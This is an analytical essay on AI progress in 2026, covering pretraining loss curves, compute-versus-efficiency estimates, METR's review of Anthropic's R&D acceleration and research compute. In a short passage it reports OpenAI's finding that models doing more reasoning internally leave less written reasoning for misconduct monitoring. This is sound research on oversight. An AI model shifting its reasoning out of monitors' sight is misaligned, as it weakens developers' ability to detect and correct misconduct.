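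In 2026 the mismatch reversed. Loss began to fall several times faster, but METR found no comparable acceleration in the ability index, as 机器之心 reports. The AECI scores suggest the same. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by 0.141, five times the fall from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. With the same gain in ability per unit of loss reduction, ability should have risen by about 50 points even with no improvement in post-training, but it rose by 27.

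There are several possible reasons. GPT-4.5's 10 points may have come partly from better post-training, which would make the rate too high. Loss on code may have fallen further than loss on other text. The index may also understate the newest models' ability because some of its tests have become too easy to measure further improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (a set of research-level problems), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench.

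This is consistent with Pachocki's claim that small falls in loss bring larger gains in ability as a model's loss approaches its floor. An index built from existing tests could miss those gains, but results on open problems would show them. His best evidence is OpenAI's record in mathematics. The company had long been giving its models open problems, so the change in results was not simply due to someone deciding to try them.

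Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether lower loss caused GPT-6 Astra's analytical ability. OpenAI attributes the model to its work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. thezvi accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematics but asks how much of the correlation exists only because everything improves over time. It would be useful to test an older base model with the same post-training on the same problems, but OpenAI has not published such a test.

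The loss thresholds are also easier to see in hindsight. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Du and colleagues found such thresholds, but in a controlled setting where models of different sizes had the same design and training text. OpenAI's models differ in both, and Pachocki's next prediction, for a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, doesn't include a specific ability that could be tested for.

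### Whether the 2026 fall is real

The losses for GPT-4 and GPT-4o may not be directly comparable. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between the two models, and thezvi mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. The newer tokenizer has about twice as large a vocabulary, so it can split the same code into fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. If it produced 5% fewer tokens, a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of about 0.96 instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a considerable improvement that the chart doesn't show. This could explain some of the flatness after 2023, but it doesn't affect comparisons among models that use the newer tokenizer.

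The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. All the models are tested on the same text, so chance is unlikely to explain a fall as large as 0.14, but it could explain differences of 0.002, such as the one between o1 and o3. A small set may also contain too few kinds of code to represent programming in general.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the curve's shape, nearly flat and then steep, is an artifact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible.

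This could happen through a change in training data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions that developers adjust the share of code in the training mix to improve pretraining. More code should lower loss on code, as it did in the small experiments by Roberts and colleagues, regardless of its effect on loss for other text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, used question-answering tests instead of fixed-text loss to compare models trained on different datasets.

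A result from Microsoft gives OpenAI's measurements some support. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its own MAI-2 Base on the same held-out code and measured a loss of 0.819. The model uses OpenAI's tokenizer, so the numbers are directly comparable. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, put the result in the same range as GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Because a second developer has reached a loss well below GPT-4.5's, the low figures are less likely to come from some peculiarity of OpenAI's training. However, this is only one model, tested only on code. Suleyman suggests that comparisons between other companies may need bits per byte and different test data.

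Anthropic's loss records provide another check because the company used its own text. Comparing percentage changes removes differences in units, but not differences between the texts.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 to best released model, November 2026 | 0.904 to 0.761 (−16%) | 0.279 to 0.237 (−15%) |
| Mid-2024 to best internal model, November 2026 | 0.904 to 0.732 (−19%) | 0.279 to 0.225 (−19%) |

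The close match may be partly luck, but it would be surprising if OpenAI's improvement were mostly an artifact and Anthropic's were the same size. The timing is less clear. Claude's loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. From April 2026 it fell by about 0.031 a year among released models, by 机器之心's dates, or 0.043 if the November internal model is the endpoint. Claude's rate therefore rose at most to a little over twice what it had been, while OpenAI's rose by a factor of seven. Claude's loss also fell by 0.029 between February 2025 and April 2026. 机器之心 lists no Claude model between those dates, so Anthropic may also have had a sharp drop then.

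### Reasoning without written steps

Reinforcement learning improves written reasoning so much that it is hard to see what pretraining contributes to analytical ability. One way around this is to test what models can solve without writing anything down first. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI did so in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) and found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining. According to 机器之心, Kaplan acknowledges that the range of tasks OpenAI's models can do without written reasoning grows as their loss falls.

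This is the clearest link in either company's record between lower loss and reasoning, as opposed to general ability. It fits the controlled experiments, in which a model that answers straight away has to do every step inside the network. A better base model could also do more reasoning between written steps, which would help explain why pretraining still matters for models that reason at length.

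The finding is a correlation across models that also differ in other ways. It doesn't measure how much a given gain in unwritten reasoning improves performance on a long proof, where the model can write out any number of steps.

OpenAI studied the subject for safety reasons. Developers check for misconduct partly by reading a model's written reasoning, and they see less of that reasoning when the model can do more of it internally. Kaplan concedes the problem but thinks monitoring models can grow stronger along with the models they monitor.

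### What lowered the loss

Neither record shows how much compute each model took to train. A larger run, better training text, a better network design or a better training procedure can each lower the loss, and the curve looks the same in every case.

Pachocki attributes most of the 2026 drop in loss to long-term investments in research and compute, and a smaller part to AI doing the research. He adds that AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. Boaz Barak, also of OpenAI, describes a loop in which clever ideas lower the loss and models with a lower loss are better at coming up with clever ideas. Barak doesn't mention compute in that description, although researchers need plenty of it to test the ideas.

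The unknown floor makes it hard to convert the fall in loss into an amount of compute. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times as much compute if methods stay the same. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.50, the fall from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra removed 35% of the reducible loss, which would take about 12 times the compute. If the floor is 0.65, it removed 56%, which would take about 100 times. These figures are only illustrative, because the formula comes from small models and ordinary text. At the industry's usual growth rate of fivefold a year, compute would have grown 56-fold over the same two and a half years, which is between the two estimates. That growth could therefore explain the whole fall or only part of it, depending on the floor.

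Better methods probably explain much of the improvement in Anthropic's models. Loss fell by 15% between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Fable 5.2, while most of the company's 2026 models stayed under 10^26 FLOP. Fable 5.2 may be an exception. Kaplan now considers loss a far better guide to a model's ability than total training compute, and he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

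Raschka takes OpenAI's curve as evidence that pretraining has not plateaued, and the figures support this reading. He would also like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, but neither company has published one.

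## How much of the gain is due to compute and how much to better methods

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the training compute behind its loss figures, so researchers have to estimate how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from better methods. They usually start from effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × compute efficiency

Researchers measure compute efficiency relative to a chosen date. If 2026 methods need one-ninth of the compute that 2024 methods needed to reach the same ability, efficiency has risen ninefold. A training run of 10^25 FLOP with 2026 methods then matches a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP with 2024 methods.

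Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year, as it has for the largest runs, and efficiency grows threefold. Effective compute then grows 15-fold. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, which makes it possible to divide the credit. They also suit the subject, because ability tends to rise by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in compute. The share due to compute is

ln 5 / (ln 5 + ln 3) = 1.61 / 2.71 = 59%

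The next table repeats the calculation for faster growth in efficiency. The last column assumes that compute grows only 1.7-fold a year.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Compute's share if compute grows 5-fold | Compute's share if compute grows 1.7-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 59% | 33% |
| 6-fold | 47% | 23% |
| 8-fold | 44% | 20% |
| 20-fold | 35% | 15% |

Anthropic's statement implies roughly the slower rate for most of its models. A model at the ceiling given in that statement would have used about 2.8 times as much compute as Epoch AI estimates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released two years earlier. For such models, compute would account for at most about a third of the gain, unless the estimate for Sonnet is too high. If Sonnet used only half the estimated compute, compute's share would rise from the 33% in the table to 44%.

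In this accounting, training on more text counts as compute, while training on better text counts as efficiency.

### Estimates from published losses and test scores

Growth in efficiency is much harder to measure than growth in compute. The best-known historical estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others. They collected published losses for hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling formula in which the compute needed to reach a given loss can fall over time. They estimated that this compute halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. That means efficiency grew 2.8-fold a year, or about 22,000-fold over the whole period.

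The estimate covers only the period before reasoning models appeared, and it may be too high. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Parker Whitfill that the models with the most compute also tended to have the best methods, which makes the two effects hard to separate in historical data. Correcting for this could reduce the estimated total gain by a factor of about ten.

Ho and colleagues made a newer estimate in December 2025 from test scores, using the scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They assumed that

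capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

where *k* is the benefit of extra compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family. Each generation had one training recipe, so differences in score within it should come from compute. The average *k* was 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. GPT-5 is 0.56 units above GPT-4.5 on this scale.

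They then calculated *b* for other models by subtracting the contribution of compute from their capability. Among record-setting models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing this by *k* and taking the exponential gives a yearly efficiency gain of about 6 times. The result depends heavily on which Llama generation supplies *k*:

| Llama generation | *k* | Yearly efficiency gain among record-setting models (95% range) | Compute's share if compute grows 5-fold |
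|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 times (2–10) | 50% |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 times (1–10) | 54% |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times (7–50) | 35% |

Across all three, the estimated gain from better methods ranges from none to 50 times a year, which would put compute's share between 100% and 29%. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure because they can't explain why compute helped that generation so much less, but they had no strong reason to exclude it. They left out distilled models.

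### Which models to compare

A developer can set a record with ordinary methods by using an enormous amount of compute. If other developers match it a year later with far less, efficiency can seem to have improved sharply. A critic raised this objection to a 2025 estimate that put such "catch-up" gains at 16 to 60 times a year, arguing that the result was due to Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models widely seen as brute-force efforts. Removing them lowered the mean from 58 to 44 times a year but left the median at 16, so the critic withdrew that claim but still thought the method unreliable.

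Ho and colleagues also calculated the gain for the models with the highest *b* at each date, which are the most efficient ones whether or not they set capability records. Efficiency among these models rose about 9-fold a year, with estimates from 3 to 40. The record-setters are the right sample for explaining why the best available model improved, so the 6-fold figure is better for that purpose. The 9-fold figure is more useful for predicting how soon a developer with fewer chips could match a given ability.

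Both figures may overstate progress in training methods. Newer models are more likely to reason at length, and neither figure includes inference compute. A model that needs half the training compute but writes 20 times as many tokens per answer is not simply more efficient. Developers may also have tuned newer models more closely to the tests, and more of the test questions may have leaked into their training data.

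### Methods that need scale

The calculation assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this in November 2025. In a small modern transformer, they replaced the improvements with older methods one at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

Most of the changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains predicted that the modern model would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design, but the measured figure was 7.9. Even with generous allowances for untested innovations, better methods accounted for a gain of less than 100 times at small scale, compared with the historical estimate of 22,000 times.

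They found most of the missing gain in the switch from LSTMs to transformers, whose advantage grows with compute. Extending their fitted curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, gave these figures:

| Change | Estimated efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times |
| A better balance of parameters and text (the Chinchilla rule) | 3.7 times |
| All other improvements included | 2.6 times |
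| Total | about 3,360 times |

The first two changes make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The main weakness is that the estimate extrapolates so far from such tiny models. A modest error in the slope of the LSTM curve would greatly change the figure of 352. However, the first two changes still made up most of the gain when the team varied the difference in slope by 25% in either direction.

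If a method's benefit depends on scale, no single division of the credit between the method and compute is correct. Suppose a new design saves a factor of 10 in compute at 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 100 at 10^24, and a developer adopts it while scaling up from 10^20 to 10^24. Effective compute, measured in terms of the old design, rises by a factor of a million. If the developer scales up first and then switches designs, compute contributes a factor of 10,000 and the design a factor of 100, so compute accounts for 67% of the gain on a log scale. If the developer switches first, the design contributes only a factor of 10 and compute contributes 100,000, so compute accounts for 83%. The two answers differ because a factor of 10 in the gain comes from combining the new design with more compute, and the order of the steps determines which one is credited with it.

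Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the reference model. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of dense transformers, because Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the mixture-of-experts saving is the same at every scale. A developer could therefore report rapid algorithmic progress relative to LSTMs by training larger models each year with the same methods.

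This makes compute more important than the 44% to 59% suggests, at least for the years before 2023. It is weaker evidence about the years since, because the experiments did not cover reinforcement learning.

### Better data

Epoch AI suggests that better data quality could account for most of the progress that researchers have credited to new algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues did not test datasets, but they cite a large comparison in which the best new dataset was about ten times as efficient as an older one, while most web datasets were within a factor of three of each other.

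They also cite Patel and Han's experiment as a sign that newer datasets could matter more. Patel and Han took a published training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models with combinations of the two. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while six years of better design and training settings cut it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounted for about two-thirds of the gain. Using both together raised efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, well below the 44-fold gain you would get by multiplying 12 by 3.7.

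The early dataset contained about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. The later ones came from much larger web collections, which their makers filtered with programs trained to recognise useful text. This filtering matters a great deal for small models because they have little capacity to waste. A frontier model has more capacity to spare for mediocre text, and a developer who filters too strictly must train it on the remaining text many times.

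The experiment probably also underestimates the value of work on model design. Much of that work keeps very large training runs stable or lets them use more chips, which saves no compute at 10^19 FLOP but makes a 10^26 FLOP run possible. The tests were also fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice questions, and the datasets included little of the synthetic text that developers now rely on. The result is good evidence that data improved small base models more than model design did, but only weak evidence about what improved the reasoning of frontier models.

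### The acceleration of 2024

Growth in compute can explain why progress sped up only if compute also began to grow faster. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, although scores from before 2023 are quite uncertain. Epoch AI later put the rate at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models that don't reason at length.

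Ho and colleagues found the same break on their own scale, with growth rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. Their method also detected a break in 38% of simulated histories that had none, so this result would not be convincing by itself. But METR's time-horizon measurements also suggest that growth sped up.

If compute grew fivefold a year throughout, Ho and colleagues' average *k* implies that compute contributed about 0.27 units a year in both periods. That is 77% of the growth before the break and 39% after it. The shares would be 55% and 28% with the *k* from LLaMA 3.1, and 91% and 47% with the *k* from LLaMA 2. The exact share is uncertain, but it falls by about half with all three values of *k*.

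Reasoning training probably explains most of the rest, although some of the gain that this calculation credits to better methods comes from inference compute. The acceleration may also be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI found it in three measures weighted heavily towards programming and mathematics, the fields best suited to reinforcement learning. A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no clear change, though it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

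### The jump with Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored well above Anthropic's earlier trend on the company's internal index, AECI. Anthropic estimated that growth had risen from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the new trend began with Opus 4.5, or from 15.7 to 67.4 if it began with Opus 4.6, two months before Mythos. The estimates differ so much because few models had come out since either date, so Mythos largely determined the slope.

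The simplest explanation for Mythos's jump above the trend is a larger training run, which would fit the model's high price and analysts' guesses about its compute. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos announcement and was back on the old trend. That would be expected if the jump came mainly from the size of one model, and harder to explain if all of Anthropic's research had suddenly sped up. However, Opus 4.7 may have been nearly finished before any faster research could help it.

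Anthropic credited human research instead. It said it had interviewed the people responsible and that they had made the advance without significant help from AI, but it kept the details secret. This doesn't rule out a larger training run, since a new method can make a larger run worthwhile. Anthropic's internal tests may also favour its own models, which would make the jump look larger than it was.

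Few people thought at the time that AI assistance was the reason Mythos was good. In an informal poll, 130 Anthropic employees estimated, on average, that Mythos made them about four times as productive, but that gain came from having the model, so it doesn't explain the model's ability. Ryan Greenblatt doubted the figure in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful to the company as having its technical staff do everything four times as fast.

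A slide from Anthropic's presentation to investors plots the "compute multiplier" for pretraining on code from July 2024 to October 2026. According to Infobae, a Spanish-language news site, co-founder Tom Brown explained that a multiplier of 4 means training the same model with a quarter of the compute, and that successive multipliers compound. The axis is logarithmic, so steady progress would appear as a straight line. Jacob Coxon, who says he left Anthropic in September, thinks the curve bends upwards. He argues that Mythos is one point on an accelerating trend, and that Anthropic could already retrain it with a fraction of the original compute.

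The chart's axis has no numbers, however, and a footnote describes the positions of the points as approximate and purely illustrative. Omar Khattab of MIT said this left the chart with no content, while a former Anthropic employee called the footnote standard legal wording. Without numbers, readers can't use the chart to calculate how much of the improvement came from methods. The fourfold gain in "compute efficiency" in the company's share offering is a separate measure, of revenue per unit of compute.

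### METR's review of Anthropic

The best evidence on the latest acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and, according to the extracts that thezvi reproduces, had internal test scores, training compute figures, measurements of algorithmic efficiency and about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

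| Calculation | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| AECI, including unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Range across different choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) highlights the lower figures. METR gave two possible reasons for the 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than other developers do. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's caveats that the index consists of tasks that are easy to check and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more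 exceptional than it is.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but training compute could still account for some of the progress. Suppose it contributed 6 of the 15 points gained each year before the acceleration and still contributes 6 of the 28.5 points gained each year now. It would explain none of the acceleration but would still account for about 21% of each year's progress, down from 40%.

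METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance causes about 80% of the current acceleration, mostly by helping researchers rather than replacing them. It thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave this little weight because people answered quickly and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

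In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running LessWrong thread, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) proposes a different cause for Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, when its progress roughly doubled in speed. OpenAI's progress had sped up by a similar amount in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's had not. If large-scale reinforcement learning simply reached Anthropic a year later, there is less need to credit AI assistance, which nobody had proposed as the cause of OpenAI's acceleration. This explanation fits METR's view of late 2025 quite well. If it is correct, Anthropic should settle at about twice its old pace, whereas growing help from AI should keep speeding it up.

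Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure which was right. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish accepted that the removal makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. The finding about training compute is more credible than most company statements because METR had the figures and was free to reach its own conclusion, but readers have to take it on trust.

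### Compute for experiments

Finding better methods also takes compute. Researchers have to train models to learn whether an idea works, and none of that compute appears in the total for the finished model. Compute could therefore have caused much of the acceleration even though training runs did not grow faster.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes this argument with a formula from Greenblatt:

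pace of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI makes researchers 3.5 times as productive and research compute stays the same, progress becomes about twice as fast (3.5^0.55 ≈ 2). This agrees with a guess by a researcher at METR (2026) in July. But a company whose researchers can test twice as many ideas has a strong reason to buy twice as much compute for testing them. If it does, doubling each input is enough to double the pace, and labour accounts for 55% of the speedup and compute for 45%. Applying this split to METR's figure of 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI assistance and 36% to research compute.

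METR's published findings don't contradict this. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is a different quantity, and found no sign that a shortage of compute for experiments would hold Anthropic back over the next year. Staff it interviewed described trying many more ideas at once, and one said that compute and ideas were now the only bottlenecks. Anthropic could probably pay for the extra experiments, since its revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, by Todd's estimate in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*.

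However, Tadepalli infers the increase in research compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than measuring it, and the exponents are also guesses. The calculation assumes that each additional chip costs the same. If chips become scarce or Anthropic has to take them from paying customers, it will add fewer, and AI assistance will account for more of the gain. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would return to 80% only if the cost of an additional unit of compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling, but doubts that it rises so steeply.

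The formula can divide a change in the pace of progress between compute and labour, but it can't divide progress as a whole. Any progress requires both labour and compute for experiments, so it makes no sense to say that compute caused 45% of all improvements in methods.

Gundlach and colleagues' results give another reason why research needs a lot of compute. Methods whose advantage grows with scale can look unimpressive in small experiments, and a few might look harmful, so researchers who can only do small runs may discard them. Khatri and colleagues saw a similar problem in reinforcement learning. A developer can therefore need far more than 10^26 FLOP for research even if it trains each finished model with less than that.
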